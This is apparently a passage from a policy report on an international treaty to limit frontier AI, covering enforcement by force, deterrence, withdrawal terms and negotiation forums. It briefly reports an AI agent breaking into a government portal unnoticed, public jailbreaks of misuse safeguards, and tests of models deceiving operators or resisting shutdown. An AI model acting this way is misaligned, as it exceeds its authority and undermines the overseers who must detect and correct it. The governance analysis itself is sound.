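Scher and colleagues go further, because they think a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. Under their draft, only parties could own or operate chips that might be used to build one. Each party would have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop such work in non-party states.

The draft would let any party take "Protective Actions" against a state, whether or not that state had joined, if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build a superintelligence in breach of the limits. These actions include sabotaging the project by cyberattack, seizing chips and destroying data centres. Except in an emergency, the party would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and limit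 harm to civilians where practical. It could not annex territory. Other parties would promise not to retaliate, and the executive council would review the action afterwards.

The draft justifies this as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to a state that suffers an armed attack, and lawyers have long disputed whether it permits a strike before an attack is imminent. The self-defence argument for striking a data centre that might produce a dangerous model in a year is very weak. The parties also could not give one another the right to bomb a country that had never agreed to the treaty. The review would offer little protection, because the executive council decides by consensus, and if the United States or China made the strike, it could apparently block a finding against itself.

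Scher and colleagues reply that states already act this way, and that explicit rules would make the threat clearer and harder to abuse. They cite the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases show that states are willing to use force, but force can backfire. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more effort into a secret weapons programme. An AI project would also be easier to hide and rebuild than a reactor, and bombing a data centre would not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere.

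A clause authorizing force would also make the protocol harder to join. Many governments that would accept inspections could not ask their parliaments to approve foreign air strikes in advance. It would be better to leave the use of force to the UN Charter.

### Deterrence by threatening AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, predicts that states will deter one another even without a treaty. If a rival came close to building superintelligence, a state would try to disable the project, fearing that the rival might lose control of the system or use it to dominate everyone else. If each power expected this, none would gain by starting such a project. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war.

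*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a series of escalating threats that starts with steps such as cyberattacks and secretly corrupting a model, and can end with destroying data centres or the factories that supply their chips. Such deterrence is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and sabotage it. Both conditions are doubtful. A missile launch is visible within minutes, but an important advance in AI may be a change to software, so a government could attack a harmless project or learn of a dangerous one only after the model was finished.

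*Against racing to AGI* (2025) defends deterrence as an alternative to racing, since states that threaten each other's projects slow both sides down. But it also warns that missiles would be the only credible threat left if developers protected their projects very well against hackers and saboteurs, and that firing missiles at a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war.

This conflicts with the rest of the protocol, which would require developers to protect their model weights from thieves. The same defences would keep out foreign saboteurs, removing the mildest steps on the ladder. Developers shouldn't leave their systems open to attack, because criminals could get in too. A safer solution is to give rivals a lawful way to stop a project, for example by stationing inspectors at the largest data centres with the authority to disconnect a suspicious cluster while officials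 investigate.

The protocol could also require a government that suspects a secret project to use the emergency channel and request an inspection before acting on its own. The MIRI agreement would give the accused state 24 hours to admit inspectors after the executive council called for an inspection. If the suspicion was wrong, an inspection could settle the matter without an attack. If the state refused, other members could start cutting off its access to chips and computing power that day.

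## Setting duration, relaxation and withdrawal

If the protocol's text or general treaty law allows withdrawal, a state that finds the limits too restrictive can leave and then train any AI model it wants, without having to cheat or turn inspectors away.

Exit terms matter more for AI than for most dangerous technologies. Nobody expects nerve gas to become safe, so states lose little by banning it permanently. A limit on AI delays medicines and other benefits, and researchers may learn to control systems that are too dangerous today. A government may therefore refuse to sign a permanent limit. But it may also refuse to restrict its own companies if a rival could withdraw from the protocol the following month.

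*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none sets a test for when it has achieved its purpose and can end. The treaties mainly regulate what happens when a state wants to leave early.

### Relaxing a limit, ending the treaty and leaving it

Suppose the protocol bans training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP. If the parties raise the limit to $10^{25}$, they have relaxed it, and all their other duties continue. If they end the treaty, inspections and incident reporting stop too. If the United States alone withdraws, the treaty continues without it. Finke calls a condition for raising the limit a relaxation condition. He treats a condition for ending the agreement as an extreme case of a relaxation condition, since a high enough limit would restrict nobody.

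Under Article 55 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number it needed to enter into force. Suppose the training ban took effect only after both the United States and China ratified it. If the United States later withdrew, China would still be bound until it withdrew too. The protocol could instead suspend the ban for everyone if either country leaves, while inspections and reporting continue among the remaining parties.

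A fixed limit also becomes looser as training methods improve. If the computation needed to train a model of a given capability kept falling threefold a year, then after five years a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP would allow models as capable as those that take $3^5 \times 10^{24} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train today, unless the council had lowered the cap.

### Four criteria and seven types of condition

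Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap training computation, that some weaker states stay outside, and that no party can switch off another's chips. The parties would then comply mainly to protect their reputations.

He judges relaxation conditions by four criteria. Accuracy is whether meeting the condition shows that the risk has fallen, even when companies try to meet it as cheaply as possible. Verifiability is whether all the parties could agree, on evidence they trust, that the condition holds. Sovereignty is whether a state keeps a realistic way out if its view of the risks changes. Precedent is whether earlier treaties have used a similar condition successfully.

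| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
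| Leaving the conditions to be specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order depends on his assumption that governments expect large economic gains from AI and fear it about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. A government less concerned about the danger would probably put sovereignty first.

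The ratings are Finke's own judgement, not the results of a survey or an experiment, and some are debatable. For an agreement with no relaxation condition, he rates precedent as medium in the table but low in the text. He rates the absence of incidents as highly verifiable, but notes that people may disagree about whether to attribute an incident to the AI system, its user or its maker. Even a medium rating seems generous, since OpenAI took 54 days to notice that its own agent had broken into an Australian government portal.

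The table is more useful for showing that the criteria conflict. A date is easy to verify but gives no information about safety. Only progress in preparedness rates high for accuracy, and treaties have rarely used anything like it. Finke's "preparedness" includes both safety research and society's ability to cope with effects such as cyberattacks and job losses.

### Five years, then a decision

Finke recommends combining several of these types. The agreement would last five years, during which the parties would set up an organisation to propose relaxation conditions. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. If unanimity seemed too unlikely, the treaty could let a chosen group of parties decide. A state could withdraw because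 of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

The two stages follow the ozone treaties, in which states agreed to do research before they agreed on cuts. Unlike the ozone cuts, the AI limits would apply from the start, and only the conditions for loosening them would come later. Setting those conditions later is sensible because states know least about AI safety when they sign and can't yet see how the limits will affect safety research.

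The arrangement is weakest if the parties are still deadlocked after five years. An extension requires agreement, so a government that wants to resume training only has to refuse. It would also have a reason to obstruct the talks on relaxation conditions from the start. Finke himself warns that developers who expect a time limit to lapse will use the remaining time to prepare. They could have their chips and data centres ready for the day after it lapses.

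It would be safer for the limits to continue until the parties approve conditions for relaxing them, by a vote that no single state can block. Some governments would hesitate to agree to limits with no end date, but they could still withdraw.

### Where the four months come from

Finke bases the notice period for withdrawal on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre for them. The parties would need to be able to withdraw in time to stay ahead. The fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale data centre allows 12 months, but the fastest completed frontier data centre took about four, so he recommends four months' notice. Of 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in 2010, only about 28 per cent had a notice period of four months or less.

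The calculation works only if a party gives notice on the day construction starts. If satellites reveal the site two months later, the party may not train until two months after the outsider is ready, though it might still catch up if it has more chips.

The calculation also assumes Finke's high compute limit, which is roughly what a single American data centre contributes to a frontier training run. Under the MIRI agreement's much lower limit, an outsider would need only about 320 chips for a 90-day run and might have them working in an existing building within weeks. Finke acknowledges that construction times could shrink if the limit covered smaller sites, and that reliable monitoring of chips would give the parties earlier warning.

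A more serious problem is that Finke's notice period is designed for the state that leaves, but the states that stay need time too. The United States already has large data centres, so it could start a training run the day its notice expired. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and China would have four months to decide whether to leave as well. The protocol could require four months' notice if inspectors confirm that an outsider is building a site above the limit, and 12 months' notice otherwise. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside state could realistically develop frontier AI.

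### When the MIRI halt would end

Scher and colleagues think their halt might have to last for decades. They write that a pause of about five years could reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard it is to make a superintelligence safe. Their draft treaty has no end date and no relaxation conditions. In the accompanying paper they suggest what the conditions might include:

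- a strong field of research on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), with a record of solving such problems over several years
- an established consensus that the methods would work on a superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
- a global AI project that proceeds with caution under international monitoring

Leaders might add progress on unemployment, concentration of power or the risk of war.

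The condition about a research record is difficult to meet during a halt. Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in more capable systems, which their treaty would forbid anyone to train. Researchers could spend ten years solving problems in today's models without learning whether their methods work on stronger ones. Someone, presumably in the monitored project, would eventually have to train a slightly more capable model to find out.

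The executive council would amend the treaty by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in place after the other was convinced that it was safe to proceed. If the condition for relaxing the halt required a particular state to join the global project, that state could also delay relaxation by staying out. The draft provides for a review conference every three years, but the conference could not lift the halt.

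Scher and colleagues accept that the halt may end before its conditions are met. Leaders might come to fear that a secret project will build superintelligence first. They would then have to weigh that danger against the danger of ending the halt and building it themselves.

### How people could game the conditions

A panel of experts could decide when to relax the limits, but the result would depend on who appoints them and how many have to agree. Suppose a panel has 20 members, it really is safe to proceed, and each member independently has a 95 per cent chance of recognising this. If the decision must be unanimous, the chance of approval is only

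$$0.95^{20} \approx 36 \text{ per cent}.$$

If the panel had to agree unanimously to relax the limits, a government that wanted to keep them could block the change by appointing one stubborn sceptic. If a majority were enough, companies could try to sway the vote by funding or hiring researchers who think their systems are safe. A panel might also weigh the dangers differently from the governments it advises, for example by caring more about extinction than about unemployment.

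Finke also considers having the panel check whether specific technical problems have been solved, using a list like that of the unsolved prize problems in mathematics. This leaves less room for opinion, but if companies must solve the listed problems before they can train, they will look for the easiest solutions that technically count.

People who want to keep the limits could stage AI incidents, as Finke points out, and people who want to lift them could stop looking for incidents. One database that he cites counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. A condition of no incidents at all would probably never hold, while one of no catastrophic incidents might hold by luck. If catastrophes happened on average once every ten years, the chance of five years without one would be

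$$e^{-5/10} \approx 61 \text{ per cent}.$$

A period without incidents involving today's models is poor evidence that stronger ones will be safe. If every reported incident delayed the relaxation of restrictions, companies would have another reason to break the protocol's reporting rules. A severe incident should therefore be able to postpone relaxation, but restrictions should never be relaxed solely because there have been no incidents.

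A mathematical proof of safety would be much harder to fake. Finke describes a plan by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to extract the algorithm a neural network has learned and prove that it meets safety requirements. Many AI developers think this is impossible for powerful systems. Even a valid proof covers only the property someone specified. For example, a proof that a model never outputs the genome of any known virus would not cover a new virus. A company could also choose a property that is easy to prove.

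Practical tests are closer to what developers can do now. In one experiment on safeguards against misuse, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a model answer ten harmful requests, and none got it to answer all ten. When the developer then opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. These safeguards would have met a relaxation condition that required only the private test. Whichever test the parties choose, they should apply it to a model at least as capable as the ones the new limit would allow, so that a company can't pass by testing a weaker one.

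The parties could also raise the limit in small steps, as Finke envisages, and test the resulting models before each further increase. This would reduce the size of any mistake, but the parties might not be able to undo it. Even if they lowered the limit again, the models already trained would still exist, and thieves might have copied them.

Finke suggests that limits on capabilities, such as a ban on systems that can copy themselves without human help, might not need relaxation conditions because they would restrict only dangerous systems. The CIGI tiers are close to such limits, but they would tempt companies to make each model look safer than it is.

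### How states have left earlier treaties

| Treaty | Duration | Notice of withdrawal | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | To the end of 1936, then until a state gives notice | 2 years | Japan, which ended it for everyone |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years, then extended indefinitely | 3 months | North Korea, though many states dispute this |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Unlimited | 6 months | United States |
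| New START | 10 years, with one extension of up to 5 | 3 months | Nobody, but it expired |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Unlimited | 12 months, and not during an armed conflict | Nobody |
| Montreal Protocol | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 4 years | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 3 years | United States, twice |

The Washington Naval Treaty did not let states withdraw early. Finke counts this as one reason for its relative success, although several parties broke its rules or its spirit. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits ended for every party two years later. During the notice period, Japanese designers were already working on the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty allowed. AI companies could similarly use a notice period to prepare for a forbidden training run, so the protocol should keep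 inspectors in place until the period ends and count such preparations as a violation.

The ABM Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. Either country could withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". President Bush gave notice in December 2001, arguing that the Soviet Union no longer existed and that the treaty kept the United States from defending itself against future attacks by terrorists or rogue states. The second argument rested mostly on predictions about third countries, which Russia had no way to contest. A government could leave an AI protocol just as easily by citing a rumoured project elsewhere. Requiring the government to show inspectors its evidence first would not prevent withdrawal, but might reveal that the evidence was weak.

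North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice in June, a day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave after one more day, arguing that it had served the rest of the notice period ten years earlier. It blamed hostile American policy and a resolution by the IAEA. The United States and many other states still don't recognise the withdrawal, but this did not prevent North Korea from testing a bomb in 2006. An AI protocol should specify that a state which suspends its notice must serve a full new notice period if it later decides to withdraw.

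Scher and colleagues cite North Korea as a reason to deter withdrawal. Under their agreement, a departing state would have 12 months to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines or make them permanently unusable, and other parties could still use force against it afterwards. They found no real precedent for such a clause. The clause might work against a small country that had received its chips through the agreement, but it is hard to imagine the United States leaving and then sending its chips to a place that China had approved. They also mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. Either government, or a hacker, could misuse such a switch in an unrelated dispute.

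New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, ended without either side withdrawing. President Biden had extended it for five years in 2021, and the text allowed no further extension (CBS News, *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires*). In September 2025 Russia offered to keep the main limits for another year, without verification (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). President Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Six days later Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

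Trump wanted a better treaty, but no negotiations had begun by November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the American, Chinese and Russian presidents then promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. An AI agreement with a fixed end date could also expire without a replacement, even if neither side wanted its limits to disappear. Informal restraint would also be less reassuring for AI than for nuclear weapons, because satellites can detect missile silos but not what a data centre is computing.

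### When the text is silent

Drafters who can't agree on exit terms may be tempted to leave them out. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would then supply most of the missing rules. The United States has signed but never ratified the convention, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law.

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states can end or leave a treaty as its text provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If a treaty has no provision on ending or leaving, Article 56 lets a state withdraw only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and the state must give at least 12 months' notice. Governments would probably disagree about whether either exception applied. One could argue that arms-control treaties normally allow withdrawal, and another that a ban meant to prevent extinction makes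 no sense if states can leave.

Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis for their consent, and the change radically transforms their remaining duties. The state also can't rely on a change that its own breach caused. Finke thinks the most likely case would be an outside state gaining a realistic chance to develop more advanced AI than the parties have. But the parties could hardly claim that they did not foresee this if they had discussed outside projects during the negotiations.

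Better safety research would probably not be enough either. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use this rule to escape a treaty on building dams on the Danube, partly because advances in environmental knowledge had not been completely unforeseen. A state that wanted to resume training because researchers had learned to control AI would face the same objection.

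The procedure is slow as well. Under the convention (FCDO, 1980), a state relying on Article 62 must normally wait three months for objections. If another party objects, the two must seek a peaceful settlement, and if they haven't reached one after 12 months, either can start conciliation. A government that fears a rival's training run is unlikely to wait that long.

Under Article 44, a state that withdraws must leave the whole treaty unless the text provides otherwise. A government that withdrew only because it objected to the training limits would therefore also stop reporting incidents and admitting inspectors, when other states most needed to know what it was doing. The protocol could let a state withdraw from only the training limits and stay bound by the protocol's other duties.

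## Bringing a draft to negotiation

Once a draft is complete, governments still have to decide who will negotiate it and where. That choice largely determines which states will accept the result. Governments made it in opposite ways for two arms treaties.

### The 1963 test ban: three powers first

American, Soviet and British diplomats began negotiating a nuclear test ban in Geneva in 1958, and five years later they were still arguing over inspections. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow. In early July the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. The negotiators met on 15 July and agreed on a text ten days later. The Limited Test Ban Treaty took effect on 10 October, and more than 100 other states eventually joined.

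The talks moved quickly mainly because the negotiators dropped the part they couldn't verify. Each side could already detect tests in the atmosphere from outside the other's territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors. It also helped that the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders and that only three governments had to agree.

The United States and the Soviet Union then moved their tests underground and carried out more of them than they had before the treaty. France and China took no part in the talks and refused to sign. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The three original parties kept a veto over any amendment.

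The United States and China could agree on a short AI text in the same way, but AI has no good equivalent of an atmospheric test. The nearest is probably a very large data centre, which is visible by satellite, but satellites can't show what it is computing. The two countries should also consult the states most likely to have frontier developers next, which could otherwise refuse to sign, as France and China did with the test ban.

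### The 1997 landmine ban: without the great powers

In May 1996, states negotiating by consensus agreed only to weak limits on anti-personnel mines. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every government that wanted a complete ban to return to Ottawa and sign one by the end of 1997. Delegates settled the text in Oslo in less than three weeks, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and refused to sign when the others rejected them. In December 1997, 122 states signed. The United States, Russia and China have never joined.

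The ban still influenced some of the states outside it. Legal trade in the mines almost stopped, and the United States used hardly any for decades. But after Russia invaded Ukraine, five parties that border Russia, including Finland, decided they needed mines again, and they left between December 2025 and February 2026.

A similar AI treaty would be weaker, because armies had other ways to defend a border, while governments see no substitute for frontier AI. States that train few frontier models could not stop the states that train many. They would have some leverage, though, because the Netherlands, home of the chipmaking-machine company ASML, signed both of the international AI declarations launched in September and November 2026.

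### Comparing the forums

| Forum | Who is present | Speed | Legitimacy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | All 193 member states | Slow: the UN cybercrime treaty took five years | High | Negotiators weaken the text to satisfy everyone |
| Standalone conference | States that accept the invitation | 14 months for landmines | Depends on who comes | Great powers can stay away |
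| AI summits | Many governments, with companies and researchers | A declaration at each meeting | Moderate | Each host sets a new agenda |
| US–China core | The two leading developers | Days or months, once the leaders agree | Low elsewhere | Everyone else bears risks that two states decide on |
| Middle-power coalition | Governments without most of the frontier developers | Months | Moderate | It can't bind the main developers |

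The General Assembly can start negotiations by passing a resolution, even if the United States votes against it. It can also adopt a text that one state has blocked elsewhere. In 1996 India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in a Geneva body that works by consensus. Australia took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The Assembly would therefore be a good place to adopt an AI protocol and open it to all states, even if a smaller group wrote it. But a large majority can't replace the consent of the states that matter most, since India never signed the test-ban treaty and it is still not in force.

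The Assembly has also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and scheduled its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. Every member state can take part, but the dialogue covers only non-military AI and produces a summary by its chairs rather than a treaty. The meetings could still show which states would support a protocol.

The AI summits have become less concerned with safety. In *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, Olson notes that AI companies agreed to specific tests at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. By February 2025, the "AI Safety Summit" had become the "AI Action Summit". The final Paris text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Prime Minister's Office, 2025), prioritized issues such as jobs, energy and access to AI. Sixty-one countries signed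 it, including China but not the United States or Britain, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. Vice President Vance had warned against excessive regulation, while a British spokesperson complained that the text was not clear enough about global governance. Making it clearer to satisfy Britain would probably have put the United States off further.

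Another possible forum is the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China, India and Brazil. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, intends to give AI a leading place when Britain chairs the group in 2027, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The G20 has no permanent staff and works by consensus, so it would be better suited to reaching a political agreement between leaders than to drafting a treaty.

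### The United States and China

The American government prefers voluntary commitments from AI companies and direct talks with China. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI company. TNOnline's *EUA* reports that the companies have since agreed to set up internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to set minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Observers will soon be able to check whether the companies are meeting these deadlines, but the government has no legal power to enforce the accord.

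At a White House press conference in November, Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" because superintelligence "may be too super", KJZZ reports. He also said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly calls an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The administration seems willing to reduce shared dangers as long as this doesn't slow American companies.

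China's government is more favourable to international institutions. In 2023 it supported UN discussions on a body to govern AI, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. His proposal emphasised helping developing countries to use AI, so the organization might not have any power over dangerous models. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The statement is promising, but Xi did not offer to limit Chinese developers or admit inspectors.

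In September the two presidents had also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)). On 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). It is unclear whether officials have held a formal session or whether the presidents' conversation was meant to count as one. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

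### The middle powers and the United Nations

Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September. Its first signatories came from the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Other leaders can still join.

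The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deploying a model, and want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the IAEA (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026)). The Call doesn't specify the thresholds or commit anyone to negotiations (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026)). The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it at the launch.

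UN Secretary-General Guterres had named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats a few days earlier, and he welcomed the Call, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). He can encourage states to negotiate, but only states can give the new institution any power.

France organised a second declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. About 50 people took part, including Bessent and the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway appear as signatory governments in Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026), which relies on a Canadian government statement. Global News also names Japan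 in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*

The Paris signatories promised to build a common framework for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and to publish non-sensitive results in a shared database. They will also study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. The governments agreed to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders, which would be a useful start on one of the protocol's common standards. But the text is not binding, and the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with everything in it but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

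The leaders of these countries do not generally see their coalition as a substitute for the great powers. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who signed both declarations, wants France, Canada, the United States and China to work together (Anews, *Mark Carney urges leading AI powers to join forces*, 2026). The coalition may lose some influence if President Trump carries out his threat to stop American companies from building data centres abroad, because fewer of its members would then host frontier computing.

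### Companies and campaigners

Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the White House accord and the Paris Call. Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere and five smaller companies signed the Paris Call, but Google and Meta did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. No Chinese developer signed either text. The companies that signed the Paris Call promised to publish their models' known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate the models and build in ways to shut them down. A binding protocol could turn these promises into duties without surprising the companies that made them, and would remove the advantage held by companies that had promised nothing.

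Company leaders' support for an agreement is weak evidence that they would accept a specific limit. VOA reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are. But Meta has not joined the Paris Call.

Campaigners for a ban think promises about testing don't address this danger. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for it. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, responded to Wang by urging Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said this could not wait until 2027. A US ban would cover most of the leading companies,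 but it would not restrain Chinese developers, so its supporters would still need an agreement with China.

The Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch has the opposite worry, that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing existing laws, including those against hacking, and by threatening executives with prison. They don't need a treaty for this, but the states that might suffer from an American or Chinese model can't make either government enforce its own laws. The protocol would at least give them a right to complain.

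### Is agreement possible, and whom would it favour?

Many people think the United States and China will never agree on binding limits, because each suspects that a deal would help the other. An American critic can argue that journalists, courts and whistleblowers would expose cheating by an American company, while China could hide a project more easily. A Chinese critic can argue that a halt would preserve the American lead in chips. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad, and China's government objected.

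Both suspicions can be reasonable, because they concern different parts of an agreement. A limit without good verification favours the state that is better at hiding violations, while a freeze favours the state that is ahead when it begins. Drafters can reduce the American worry with inspections and the Chinese one with matched steps and easier access to safe AI, but China would then have to admit inspectors and the United States would have to give up part of its lead.

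Supporters of an agreement reply that the two rivals share an interest in avoiding disaster. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the test ban less than a year after nearly going to war, and they went on competing in almost everything else. Bessent similarly says the agreement to keep humans involved in major military operations has "nothing to do with competition". A technological lead also doesn't protect a country from its own models, as the OpenAI incidents showed.

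This reply is persuasive for warnings and tests, which do not change either country's relative position. It is less persuasive for limits on training, where a government has to compare the danger of its own systems with the danger of falling behind. Trump has moved slightly on this question. According to The Straits Times, he was reluctant to add guardrails in September because he feared losing the American lead, but he announced some two months later. He has not said what they are, so it is too early to know whether he would accept any restriction on an American company.

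### A workable order of steps

States should start with the duties that affect the balance of power least and use each step to learn what they need for the next. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, similarly suggests that the US and China may want to begin with something easy on trade and build trust. Early steps such as incident notices, joint tests and a pilot inspection would also probably not need the two-thirds vote in the US Senate that a treaty requires.

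Governments may take the easy steps and then stop. If the four steps ran one after another, taking 6, 12, 18 and 24 months, binding limits would be five years away. The steps should therefore overlap, with lawyers drafting the limits while engineers test the inspections. The dates below are targets counted from the day the talks begin.

| Step | Target | Sign of success | Sign of a stall |
|---|---|---|---|
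| Incident notice | 6 months | A government warns another about a real incident before the victim finds it | A government learns of a serious incident from the press |
| Common testing standards | 1 year | Institutes in rival countries test the same model and reach the same verdict | Each country accepts only its own results |
| Verification pilot | 2 years | Inspectors find violations that the host has planted | Neither country will name a site |
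| Binding limits | 3 years | The United States and China both ratify, and a company has to change its plans | Leaders sign a text that no legislature votes on |

A year without notices could mean that there were no incidents or that nobody reported them. The two governments should run regular drills and compare the notices they receive with incidents that independent researchers discover. They should also keep the line separate from their trade disputes, so that neither side can switch off the warnings as a bargaining tactic. Their tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

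Institutes could begin work on the testing standards with models whose weights are public. American and Chinese testers could download the same file, and no company would have to reveal a secret. They might first test whether a model deceives its operators or resists shutdown, since tests about biological weapons can themselves contain dangerous information. If both institutes tested 20 models and disagreed about the risk tier of only one or two, governments could start relying on each other's results. If they disagreed about half, a rule based on those tests would be unworkable. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, has said that states may take different approaches to monitoring models, so the standards may have to specify how testers measure an ability and let each country choose its tools.

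The verification pilot has a good precedent. In 1988 American scientists measured a Soviet underground nuclear explosion at the Soviet test site, and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. The results helped the two governments agree on how to verify the 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests, which took effect in 1990. For AI, each country could open one data centre to the other's inspectors for several months. The host would secretly run some forbidden training jobs, and the inspectors would try to find them.

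The number of trials matters. If inspectors found all ten of ten planted violations, the true detection rate could still be as low as about 74 per cent, because

$$0.74^{10} \approx 0.05.$$

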